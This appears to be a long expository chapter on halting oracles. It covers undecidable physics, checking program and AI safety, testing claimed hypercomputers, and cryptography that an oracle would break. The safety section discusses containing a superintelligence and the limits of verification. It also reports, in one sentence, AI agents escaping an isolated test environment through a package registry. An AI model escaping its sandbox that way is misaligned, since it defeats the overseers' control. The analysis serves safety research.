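In chemistry and materials science, the data are often excellent. All copper-63 atoms in their lowest energy state are identical, and physicists know the equations that govern their electrons, but solving those equations is difficult. Describing a general quantum state of 300 particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations work well for many materials and badly for others.

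A halting oracle would remove this difficulty. A civilization could use the bit-by-bit method described earlier to calculate a new alloy's strength from the arrangement of its atoms, or to find the strongest alloy up to a given complexity. Quantum computers would help with many of the same problems, though probably not all.

*Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) points out that simulating every step is one way to calculate a system's behavior, and that theoretical physics looks for shorter methods. Some systems may have no general shortcut. An oracle would provide one whenever a program could simulate the system and its starting state were known.

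### Undecidable motion

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) describes systems whose long-run behavior no program can determine, even from an exactly known start. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, the calculation can be trivial. Suppose a number starts at 0.31415926 and loses its first decimal digit at each step. After four steps it is 0.5926. Predicting t steps ahead requires about t extra digits of the starting number, but anyone who has them can read off the answer.

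Moore found a way to compute with the digits of a particle's position. The particle bounces between a finite number of curved mirrors, and the digits represent the tape of a Turing machine. Some mirrors spread the particle's possible paths apart and others squeeze them together, which shifts the digits left or right. The arrangement of mirrors also changes the digits near the machine's head. The particle enters a certain region exactly when the Turing machine halts. No program can decide for every starting point whether the particle will ever enter that region.

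An oracle would settle it with one query for any starting point that a program can specify. A second-level oracle could determine whether the particle enters the region infinitely often, which is a Π₂ question.

Researchers have since found undecidable questions in other physical models. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes a proof by Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf about the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest energy state. They designed an imaginary material that has a gap if a given program halts and no gap if it runs forever. Eva Miranda and colleagues designed a fluid flow in which no program can decide whether a floating object will ever reach a certain place.

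All these models contain something infinite, such as an endless grid of atoms or a position with infinitely many digits. In a real box one meter wide, Moore's particle could store only about 50 bits before the digits referred to distances smaller than an atomic nucleus. Moore replies that physicists use infinite models to understand finite things, so the results are still relevant to what theory can predict.

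Random noise weakens the case further. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) studied systems with a fixed number of variables, each confined to a limited range. They proved that adding a small amount of random noise at each step almost always makes the long-run statistics computable, even if they were uncomputable without it. Noise can therefore make the climate easier to calculate even though it makes the weather on a particular day harder to predict. For systems like these, an oracle would save time but would not make any new statistics available.

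Braverman and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer with unlimited storage can run any program despite noise. Their theorem doesn't cover such a computer, because its number of variables has no limit. Undecidable behavior is therefore more likely to matter for a civilization's own expanding computer network than for the weather.

### Forecasting and steering

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, used chaos to argue against the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have practically unlimited power. They imagined a superintelligence with unlimited computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. Chaos would limit it to short-range forecasts, though it could often predict a chaotic system's averages and typical patterns. Even these can become unpredictable if the patterns themselves change chaotically, or if the system can settle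 into several patterns depending on its starting state.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably limits the prediction of some important aspects of human behavior, because individual neurons and small networks of neurons can be chaotic. They acknowledge that how much chaos affects the brain as a whole is uncertain. If they are right, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely for a long time. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of story this casts doubt on, in which a machine's remark slightly changes someone's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events that only the machine foresaw.

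Critics accept the limits on forecasting but doubt that they restrict power much. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that a machine could outsmart humanity despite these limits.

Controlling a system usually takes much less foresight than forecasting it. For example, if a pole is balanced on a moving cart and nobody corrects it, its tilt might double every fifth of a second. Over ten seconds the tilt would double 50 times, so a forecaster would need about 15 extra digits of data at the start to predict the pole's motion. A controller can measure the tilt roughly, move the cart, and measure again. Control theorists have proved that, for a simple system like this, the controller needs only a little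 more than one bit of information per doubling, or about five bits a second. In total, that is about as much information as the forecaster needs, but the controller can collect it along the way.

Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. Laskar describes simulations in which he repeatedly tried 15-meter changes in the planets' positions and kept whichever version made Mercury's orbit most elongated. After 13 rounds, covering less than 3.5 billion years, the orbit was elongated enough for Mercury to collide with Venus. A civilization could use the same method in reverse to keep the planets apart. It would have to measure their positions with errors smaller than its pushes and correct the orbits long before each forecast became unreliable.

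To steer a system, a civilization must be able to act on it in time. It couldn't steer a flash that was already on its way, or choose when an atom decays. If two civilizations were pushing the same planets towards different orbits, each would also have to allow for the other's next push.

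## Checking whether a program is safe

A program's starting state consists only of text and input, so anyone can copy it exactly, unlike the state of a planet or a storm. A halting oracle could therefore answer many safety questions about programs with certainty. Other safety questions need a stronger oracle, and some depend on facts that no oracle supplies.

### "Never" and "always eventually"

One example is a program that controls the traffic lights at each end of a bridge that cars can cross in only one direction at a time. Once a minute, the program checks whether a car is waiting on the left. If so, it turns the left light green and the right light red. Otherwise it does the reverse. One car then crosses. A second program specifies when cars arrive, so the two programs together describe a complete small world.

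One requirement is that the lights are never both green. A civilization can write a monitor program that simulates the bridge minute by minute and halts if both lights are green. One query about whether the monitor ever halts determines whether the requirement always holds. The requirement is Π₁, since it has the form "for every minute, at most one light is green".

Another requirement is that every car eventually crosses. This is a Π₂ statement because it says that for every car, there exists a minute in which it crosses. As with the twin prime conjecture earlier, a program with a halting oracle checks the cars one by one and halts if it finds one that never crosses. A second-level oracle then determines whether that program halts. If it runs forever, every car crosses.

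The question can be very hard even for this simple controller. Suppose a new car arrives on the right every minute, and one arrives on the left in every minute t except when t and t + 2 are both prime. Cars on the right can cross only in those exceptional minutes, one at a time, so they all cross eventually if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that the two kinds of requirement differ in difficulty, because a halting oracle can decide for every program whether it ever performs a forbidden action, but not whether it answers every request.

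Setting a deadline makes the second requirement easier to check. "Every car crosses within an hour" is Π₁, because a monitor can halt when some car has waited more than an hour. In the example, the car that arrives on the right in minute 8 crosses in minute 71, after 63 minutes, so the controller fails this requirement. A civilization that cared only about deadlines would not need the second-level oracle.

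Pérez-Acle also considers secrecy, which requires a program to publish the same values whichever of two secrets it holds. If an observer sees the values but not when they appear, this requirement is Π₂, because each value published in one case must eventually appear in the other. If the observer also has a clock, the requirement is Π₁, because any difference shows up at a definite moment.

### Rice's theorem and the harm problem

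Without an oracle, no program can answer even the first kind of question for all programs. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a general theorem of this sort about properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it.

The proof shows that a method for deciding the property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.) Let G be a program that has the property. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P halts, does whatever G would do. The new program has the property if and only if P halts.

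The theorem does not cover every property of a program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, are decidable. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that escaping from a sandbox is something a program does while running, not a property of the function it computes. The same construction still shows that escape is undecidable, as long as running a harmless program first would not prevent a later escape.

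Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a program that runs another program T in isolation, then harms people if and only if T halts. Deciding whether this program is harmful requires deciding whether T halts, so a program that could always tell whether other programs are harmful would solve the halting problem. They conclude that no program can reliably let the machine act when it would do no harm and stop it otherwise.

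A halting oracle would remove this obstacle, because whether a program ever carries out HarmHumans is a single halting question, but it would not decide every property that Rice's theorem covers. Among the examples that Alfonseca and colleagues list, deciding whether a program accepts exactly one input takes two queries, one to check whether it accepts at least one input and another to check whether it accepts at least two. Deciding whether two programs halt on exactly the same inputs is a Π₂ problem and needs a second-level oracle.

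### Programs written to be checked

Undecidability rules out a method that works for all programs, but a civilization can choose which programs to build. Kang and Kim describe the usual way to prove a particular program safe, which is to find an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, stays true after every step and rules out a violation. For the bridge controller, the invariant is that at most one light is green. It holds at the start if both lights are red, and every step preserves it by setting one light to green and the other to red. This two-line proof covers infinitely many minutes and any pattern of arrivals. Engineers have verified a compiler and the core of an operating system with much longer proofs. Kang and Kim recommend designing systems that contain AI agents so that a proof of safety exists before deployment.

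Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricting the programs would help. They argue that a superintelligent machine would use a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But many programs in such a language are easy to prove safe, including the bridge controller. The better objection is that safety proofs for the most useful programs might be too hard to find.

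A checker does not have to classify every program either. In Pérez-Acle's analysis, it needs only a list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Any such list will leave out some safe programs. For example, a program could search for a proof of its own safety under the checker's rules and do something forbidden if it finds one. If the rules never approve an unsafe program, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever. It is therefore safe, but the checker can never approve it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) makes a related argument about verifiers that may answer "don't know".

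Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases are rare unless someone constructs them. This is only mildly reassuring, because a capable adversary would not choose programs at random. With an oracle, a civilization could check these cases too. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in ZFC and do harm only if it found one. If ZFC is consistent, the program is safe and the civilization could approve it, even though ZFC cannot prove it safe.

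### Programs that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems only from components with proven properties and requiring every system to halt. A filter could then check each output before use and substitute an approved one if necessary. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, warns that running a model in a loop, as AI agents do, can remove the guarantee of halting. A counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps restores that guarantee.

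Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Suppose a program takes any even number above 2 and outputs "safe" if it is the sum of two primes and "unsafe" if it is not. The program halts on every input, but proving that it never outputs "unsafe" would prove Goldbach's conjecture. The question becomes decidable if the number of possible inputs is also finite, as it is for a system that runs for a fixed number of steps and so can read only a limited amount of input. A system that halts can still do harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee it.

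Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check on one finite system would not cover what the system becomes after it modifies itself. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly concludes that the safety of agents that use tools is decidable under a set of constraints, but becomes undecidable if any one of them is lifted. A halting oracle would help in both cases. A program that rewrites itself is still an ordinary program, so one query can cover all its later versions, provided the monitor includes every source of new code.

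Safety, like halting, is decidable in principle for any machine with finite memory, which includes every real computer. But a computer with 1,000 bits of memory and no outside input could take about 10³⁰¹ steps to stop or repeat a state. Pérez-Acle proved that every ordinary checker must have running times of this kind for some programs. A program could run any much faster checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, as in Lloyd's argument about forecasts of decisions. This argument doesn't apply to a halting oracle, because an ordinary program can't run one.

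### Neural networks

Running a fixed neural network once takes a fixed amount of computation, so anyone with enough time could try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits. An oracle would therefore save time but would not answer any previously undecidable question. For example, a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values. If each may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, versions of the image. The oracle would determine with one query whether the network mislabels any of them.

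Existing tools avoid trying every version by calculating the range of values that each layer of the network could produce, given the range from the layer before. If even the worst final values give the right label, the tools have proved the property. The ranges are often too wide. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and the network adds x to −x. The result is always 0, but adding the two ranges gives −1 to 1. Splitting the problem into x below 0.5 and x above 0.5 narrows the range to −0.5 to 0.5 in each half. Tools keep splitting until they prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time.

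α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest for such tools, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a team built the runner-up, which settled 3,108, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. The networks tested included aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 300 neurons and an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

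The 94% result covers the questions in the competition's main track, not everything people would like to know about neural networks. Various researchers proposed the questions, and the competing teams voted on which sets to include. Many concerned only small changes to a single image. On a broader set of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 within 1,000 seconds each. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that tools for large networks usually leave some questions unanswered.

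Language models are much harder to verify. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 units. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only observe the model's answers may have to try every one. Methods that look inside the model have made limited progress. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested its method on the first two layers of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. In the second layer, the method certified 47.9% of one type of claim, for input changes of up to 0.001. A halting oracle could check all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts with one query, as long as a program could recognize a forbidden answer.

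### What the oracle leaves open

Kang and Kim identify four ways things can go wrong even with a complete safety proof. The table shows which would remain if a civilization used a halting oracle instead of a proof.

| What the safety proof relies on | With a halting oracle |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | No longer needed, but the oracle must be reliable |
| The axioms are consistent | No longer needed |
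| The formal definition of a violation matches what people mean | Still needed |
| The model matches the system in use | Still needed |

The first risk is real, since in 2026 the developers of Lean fixed four bugs, all found with the help of AI, that could have let its core checker accept invalid proofs. The last two risks are harder to remove. The theorem about superintelligence assumes that an operation that harms humans is labelled, but real programs have no such label. An instruction that sends an email could be harmless or could start a war. As with the objectives discussed earlier, someone has to define harm before the oracle can search for it.

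The system's surroundings can also differ from the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment through its package registry, a service for downloading software. According to Kang and Kim, the tests had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but it could also send requests to other servers. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid for the model but would not have prevented the escape, and the same is true of an oracle's answer.

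People are even harder to model. An exact simulation would need data that nobody has, and might create conscious minds. The monitor could instead allow for every possible human response, but then it would reject almost any useful program, because somebody could misuse even honest advice about chemistry. The civilization would have to decide which human responses to allow for, and it could be wrong.

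Hardware can also behave differently from its model. Ladner and colleagues describe a mild case: verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results, so an input close to a boundary may pass on one machine and fail on another. A stray particle can also flip a bit in memory. The monitor could try flipping any one bit at any step, and the civilization would still need only one query, but the answer would not cover faults that the model left out. It also would not cover programs that consult the oracle themselves, because checking those takes a stronger oracle.

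One query would remove perhaps nine-tenths of the safety problem for software with a precise specification and few outside connections, such as a compiler or the bridge controller. For an AI system that advises people and acts in the open world, it may remove between a tenth and a fifth. These fractions are guesses. The query would show whether the system could ever break its stated rules within the model, but people would still have to write the right rules and model the world accurately enough.

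## Testing a machine that is claimed to be a hypercomputer

A civilization might get an oracle from someone else without knowing how it works. In *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) imagined aliens offering to sell Earth sealed boxes that, they say, solve the halting problem at one query per hour. They give away one sample, which nobody may open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses Solomonoff induction, so it gives halting oracles zero probability and attributes the sample's perfect record to chance. Dai thought that people would, and should, be willing to believe in the boxes if the evidence were strong enough.

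### What a run can show

The simplest test is to ask the machine whether a program halts and then run the program. If the program halts, running it will eventually show whether the machine's answer was right, but if it never halts, running it will never show this.

If the machine answers that a program halts, a tester can ask whether it halts within a thousand steps, a million steps and so on. If the answer is false, the machine must either eventually say yes to one of these limits, which running the program that far might disprove, or keep saying no forever. If the machine answers that a program never halts, the tester needs a proof that the program runs forever. But if people already have that proof, the aliens could have found it too, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the machine is a hypercomputer.

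### Finite tables and fast fakes

The logician Martin Davis wrote as early as 1958 that aliens might one day present humanity with such a device. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, he imagines the unveiling of a machine that prints a sequence no Turing machine could generate. However long the audience watches, it sees only finitely many numbers, which some ordinary program could also print. Likewise, Dai's box would give about 8.8 million answers in 1,000 years, and an ordinary program could reproduce them from a table of roughly one megabyte.

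A fake could work even if its makers did not know the questions in advance. It could contain a link to a computer like the planetary one described earlier, run each program for an hour, and answer "never halts" if the program was still running. It would be wrong only about programs that halt after more than 3.6 × 10⁴⁵ steps. Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, raised another possibility, that P equals NP and the aliens have a fast method for such problems. He added that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

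The mathematician Timothy Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, worried that the finite-table argument proves too much. It also seems to show that nobody can know that an ordinary computer multiplies correctly, since nobody can test every pair of numbers. Physical laws also go beyond the finite evidence for them. The philosopher Toby Ord (2004), replying to Davis, accepted that verification is a serious problem, but thought it arises because people cannot trace a hypercomputer's steps by hand.

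Ord's distinction can be stated exactly. "This calculator always multiplies correctly" is a Π₁ claim, so if it is false, some finite check will expose the error. "This box is always right about halting" is Π₂, because for every program the box says will halt, there must exist a step at which it does. Some false boxes would therefore pass every finite check. No ordinary testing program would settle on the right verdict for every possible box, even if it could run forever and revise its verdict.

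### The zero prior

Every hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture is an ordinary program, and no ordinary program can keep giving correct halting answers forever. A program that tossed coins could do so only with probability zero. As correct answers came in, an AI using this mixture would give more weight to larger lookup tables and to faster ordinary computers imitating an oracle, but it would never give any weight to a true oracle.

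A stronger mixture has the same problem with stronger oracles. Dai pointed out that a mixture of programs with a halting oracle gives zero probability to a second-level oracle, and the same happens at each higher level. He also considered weighting objects by their shortest description in set theory. That would allow for every oracle discussed so far, but not for a device that decides every statement of set theory, because such a device has no finite description in that language. He argues in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that any similar formalization of induction will have this flaw.

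The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), a discussion that Dai started. He argued that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume a computable universe. It competes with every computable way of assigning probabilities, including the reasoning of people who believe in oracles, as long as that reasoning is computable. Suppose we score each predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a person's prediction method is a K-bit program, Solomonoff induction never falls more than K bits behind in total, whatever is in the box. The fraud-protection AI would therefore come to expect correct answers to questions that people could check, and would give zero probability only to the claim that the answers stay correct forever.

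A variant of the story replaces the box with a sheet of paper. The aliens say it shows the first thousand binary digits of Omega, the halting probability, and over several generations people verify a few dozen. As more digits pass, Solomonoff induction comes to give the next one on the sheet a better than 50% chance of being right, even though ordinary programs without the sheet can predict Omega's digits no better than coin tosses. The sheet is part of the data, so a short program can predict that each verified digit will match it. If this program is 20 bits longer than one that treats the digits as coin tosses, it is about a million times as probable as that one after 40 matches.

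The remaining disagreement is about the digits nobody will ever verify. A person can believe that these digits are correct, but Solomonoff induction assigns probabilities only to future observations. The running total for Omega could also show that the number on a sheet was too low, by exceeding it, but could never show that it was too high.

Dai accepted that a computable person could not beat Solomonoff induction by log score, but argued that such a person might still make better bets. In one of his games, a sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, BB(2) ones and a zero, BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. Betting on zero pays 1 when the next digit is a zero, and betting on one always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The zeros soon become so rare that a person should always bet on one. Solomonoff induction keeps betting on zero at positions with short descriptions, such as twice the last Busy Beaver number.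 Its losses grow without limit, but they stay small between one zero and the next, and the wait for the next zero soon exceeds any civilization's lifetime. Dai's other point, which matters more in practice, is that someone who uses a real oracle to think is no longer an ordinary program, so Yudkowsky's guarantee no longer applies.

### Practical tests of a sealed box

A tester can write programs that only the tester knows will halt or run forever. Suppose a public function stretches any 256-bit seed into 512 bits that look random.

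1. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, choose a random seed and stretch it. If it lands tails, toss 512 more coins and write down the results.
2. Write a program that tries every seed, halts if one of them produces the 512 bits, and otherwise loops forever.
3. Ask the box whether the program halts. After heads it does. After tails it almost certainly doesn't, because only one 512-bit string in 2²⁵⁶ or more has a seed.

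A fake that cannot tell stretched bits from random ones has one chance in a trillion of passing 40 such tests. But passing shows only that the box can search 2²⁵⁶ seeds or has a shortcut, and an ordinary computer could do either.

Turing's halting proof provides another test. If people suspect that the box contains an ordinary program F, they can build the proof's program D, which does the opposite of what F predicts. They then run F themselves to find out what D will do, and ask the box whether D halts. A correct answer rules out F. However, there are infinitely many candidate programs, and if F needs an hour on a planetary computer, so does the test.

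The civilization can also check whether the box's answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose a third program runs programs P and Q side by side and stops when either does. If the box answers that neither P nor Q halts, it must not answer that the third program halts. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil, 2007) lists comparisons of this kind among several tests. Another test uses questions whose answers people have already proved, with proofs of very different lengths. If the box's response time doesn't depend on the length of the proof, it is probably not searching for proofs. A fake could defeat this test by always waiting an hour before answering.

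A box's answers can be consistent with one another and still be false. Suppose a box answers that the 215-state machine, which searches ZFC for a contradiction, halts, and keeps all its other answers consistent with that claim. If ZFC is consistent, the claim is false, but no proof from ZFC will contradict the box. Whatever number of steps we propose, the box will answer that the machine halts later. No ordinary program could keep this up for all queries, because D would catch it, so even this box would be a hypercomputer of some kind.

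A theory of how the box works could add more confidence in its answers than further queries would. In *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004), Davis doubted that anyone would accept a sealed box's answer of "never halts" on a Goldbach program as a proof, unless the aliens explained the machine. The logician Harvey Friedman, in the same discussion, thought that experiments on a sealed device could make its answer more convincing than any existing knowledge outside mathematics. Ord (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, asked whether people would still refuse to trust a machine after 1,000 years without a detected error if settled physics also explained how it worked. Taranovsky (2004), in *Re: On Hypercomputation*, expected trust to come from a theory with many connected predictions that experiments had confirmed.

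Chow (2004), in *Re: Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, identified a weakness in this approach. An ordinary physical theory can be useful even if it fails somewhere beyond the range of measurement, but the proposed hypercomputers work only if their theories hold all the way to infinity. For example, if an accelerating machine's first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, its 145th step must be shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Experience suggests that theories eventually break down when extended that far.

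Chow also asked what people should conclude if a supposed oracle reported that a strong set of axioms was consistent. The report might increase their confidence in the axioms, in the theory behind the machine, or in neither. Most mathematicians would already be much more confident in the axioms of ZFC than in the machine, so a report about ZFC would mainly test the machine.

### Proofs by conversation

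A weak verifier can sometimes check a powerful machine's answer by questioning it. Leitsch and colleagues describe a case in which the machine, called the prover, claims that no relabelling of the points turns one network into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it picked. If the claim is true, a capable prover can always tell. If it is false, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right 40 times in a row is about one in a trillion.

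By the theorem IP = PSPACE, the problems whose answers a fast verifier can check by conversation with one prover (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (PSPACE). One prover can never demonstrate that it has an oracle this way, because an ordinary computer with enough memory can go through every possible conversation and find the most convincing replies.

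Answers are easier to check when the question has a time limit. Chow (2004), in *Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more*, accepted that a verifier could use checkable proofs to expose a fake machine that gave wrong answers about whether programs halt within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, but he saw no way to get a finite certificate that a program never halts.

Questioning two provers separately is more powerful than questioning one, as with police suspects, because neither knows what the other has been asked. According to *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), questioning several provers lets a verifier check answers to exactly the problems in NEXP, those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The survey noted that nobody had yet ruled out that provers sharing entangled particles could prove answers to uncomputable problems. Entanglement gives provers more strategies, but it does not let them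 communicate (*Interactive proofs with approximately commuting provers*, 2015).

### Two entangled provers

Ji, Natarajan, Vidick and colleagues (2020), in *MIP∗=RE*, proved that entangled provers can convince a verifier that a program halts. MIP∗ is the class of problems that a fast, non-quantum verifier can check with such provers. RE is another name for the Σ₁ level, which includes the halting problem. For a program P, the test works as follows:

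1. Two provers share entangled particles and stay far enough apart that no signal can pass between them during the test.
2. The verifier reads P's text, tosses coins, and sends each prover a question.
3. Each prover measures its particles and uses the result to choose an answer.
4. The verifier checks the pair of answers with a quick calculation.

If the program P halts, the provers have a strategy that always passes. If P never halts, no strategy passes more than half the time, so the chance of 40 passes in a row is at most one in a trillion. The verifier never runs P to the end, and its work depends on the length of P's text, not on P's running time.

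The proof relies on *compression*, which turns a long test into one that takes the verifier exponentially less work. The verifier makes the provers generate the long test's questions themselves and uses their entanglement to check that they do so honestly. In test number n, the verifier runs P for n steps. If P halts, the provers pass. Otherwise, the verifier gives them the compressed version of test number 2ⁿ. Starting from n = 2, the test numbers are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, so four compressions are enough for a program that halts after 10¹⁰⁰ steps. If P halts, the chain of tests ends in one that the provers pass automatically, and compression preserves their ability to pass, so they can also pass the first test. If P never halts, the chain never ends, and the entanglement needed to pass more than half the time grows along it, so no finite amount is enough.

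The provers don't need an oracle, because they could run P on an ordinary computer until it stopped and then calculate their strategy. If two of the aliens' boxes passed the test, the verifier would have proof that P halts but still couldn't distinguish the boxes from very fast ordinary machines.

The oracles would need an enormous amount of entanglement to prove that some programs halt. If an ordinary program could calculate a sufficient amount from the text of a program P, it could also try every strategy that uses that amount, to high enough precision, and so decide whether P halts. The amount needed therefore eventually exceeds every computable function of program length, as Busy Beaver numbers do. Even genuine oracles could not collect enough particles to prove that the longest-running programs halt.

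The method cannot be extended to prove that a program P never halts. An ordinary program can search through strategies with more and more entanglement and stop when it finds one that passes more than half the time. If passing such a test proved that P never halts, running this search alongside P would decide the halting problem, because one of the two would eventually stop.

Lin (2025), in *MIP^co = coRE*, proved that the result reverses under a different model of entanglement, the *commuting-operator* model. In this model, the provers measure one shared system, which may be infinite, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. The verifier can then confirm that a program never halts, but can no longer confirm in general that a program halts.

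| Provers | What a fast verifier can confirm |
|---|---|
| One | Answers to problems in PSPACE |
| Two, without entanglement | Answers to problems in NEXP |
| Two, with finite entanglement | "Halts" |
| Two, with commuting-operator entanglement | "Never halts" |

Finite systems cannot always approximate the infinite strategies, because if they could, the search above would solve the halting problem. If boxes kept passing Lin's test on arbitrary programs, that would be strong evidence that they contain something infinite, though nobody knows whether physics permits infinite entanglement.

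### Setting rival machines against each other

Chow (2004), in *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, imagined a second group of aliens who call the first group frauds. They say the first group has watched human mathematics and stored the right answer to everything people can check. The second group offers an ordinary computer that is 10¹⁰⁰ times as powerful as humanity's.

If two machines disagree about a computation and at least one always answers correctly, a referee with little computing power can find out which is wrong by *bisection*. Suppose one reports that a program P halts at step 10¹⁰⁰ and the other reports that it doesn't. The referee asks both for the contents of P's memory at the halfway point. If the replies differ, the disagreement starts in the first half, and if they match, it starts in the second. After about 333 halvings, the replies match at one step and differ at the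 next, and the referee carries out that single step to see which machine is wrong. If P uses a million bits of memory, the replies total only about 83 megabytes.

If the memory is too large to send, the machines would have to send short digests instead, and a machine with an oracle could find a false memory with the same digest as the true one. The step number can also be too large. A machine that falsely answers "halts" might give 10↑↑10 as the halting step, and the referee could never finish the halvings. Limiting the step number would reject some correct answers, since some six-state programs halt only after far more than 10↑↑10 steps.

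Bisection also requires a disagreement. If a program runs forever, a true oracle and a very fast fake would both answer "never halts", and the referee would have no step to check. Chow saw no real difference between choosing to believe one group of aliens and choosing to believe the other.

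## Secrets and games when only one side has an oracle

The owner of a halting oracle could use it against rivals without proving to anyone that it was genuine. Most modern secrecy would fail, because it relies on limits to what an opponent can compute. Some simpler methods would still work, and a rival with ordinary computers could protect itself in many games.

### Codes that an oracle would break

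Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, suggests calling a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it takes at least N operations, for some very large N. A halting oracle makes the number of operations irrelevant, leaving only *information-theoretic security*, meaning secrecy or authenticity that holds however much an attacker can compute.

Public-key encryption cannot have this property. It lets strangers write to each other because anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, while decrypting it is supposed to require the matching private key. An attacker with an oracle can instead write a program that encrypts every possible message, with every possible choice of random bits, until the result matches the intercepted text. The bit-by-bit method described earlier then recovers the message. Because the encryption procedure has to be public, this works against every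 public-key system that always decrypts correctly, including any not yet invented.

Digital signatures fail for a similar reason. Anyone can check a signature, so a program can search for one that passes the check. The oracle's owner could sign payments, software updates or military orders in someone else's name.

Two people also cannot agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that an eavesdropper overhears. Suppose their method always gives both of them the same key. The eavesdropper uses the oracle to find private choices by the first person that are consistent with the overheard messages. If the first person had made those choices, the second would have seen the same messages and ended up with the same key. The eavesdropper can therefore calculate the key from those choices.

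An attacker who can try every key can break a cipher with a short shared key once there is enough traffic, by looking for the key that gives readable text. According to *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*, an English letter could carry 4.7 bits of information but carries only 1.0 to 1.5, so 3.2 to 3.7 bits per letter are redundant. Dividing a 256-bit key by this redundancy gives about 70 to 80 letters. Beyond that length, the true key is probably the only one that gives readable English.

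Switching to better ciphers would not protect messages already sent. A rival that had recorded fifty years of encrypted traffic could start reading it on the day it acquired an oracle.

Reasoning alone can also weaken computational security. The main US standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm for some of these problems that scales far better than earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of cryptographers, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards this way. Other results in the same release strengthened the theory behind lattices without the structure the algorithm exploits.

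A month earlier, OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard satisfiability is. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Neither algorithm breaks a cipher in use, but both show that a computational assumption can fail without new hardware. The security of a one-time pad does not depend on such an assumption.

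### The one-time pad

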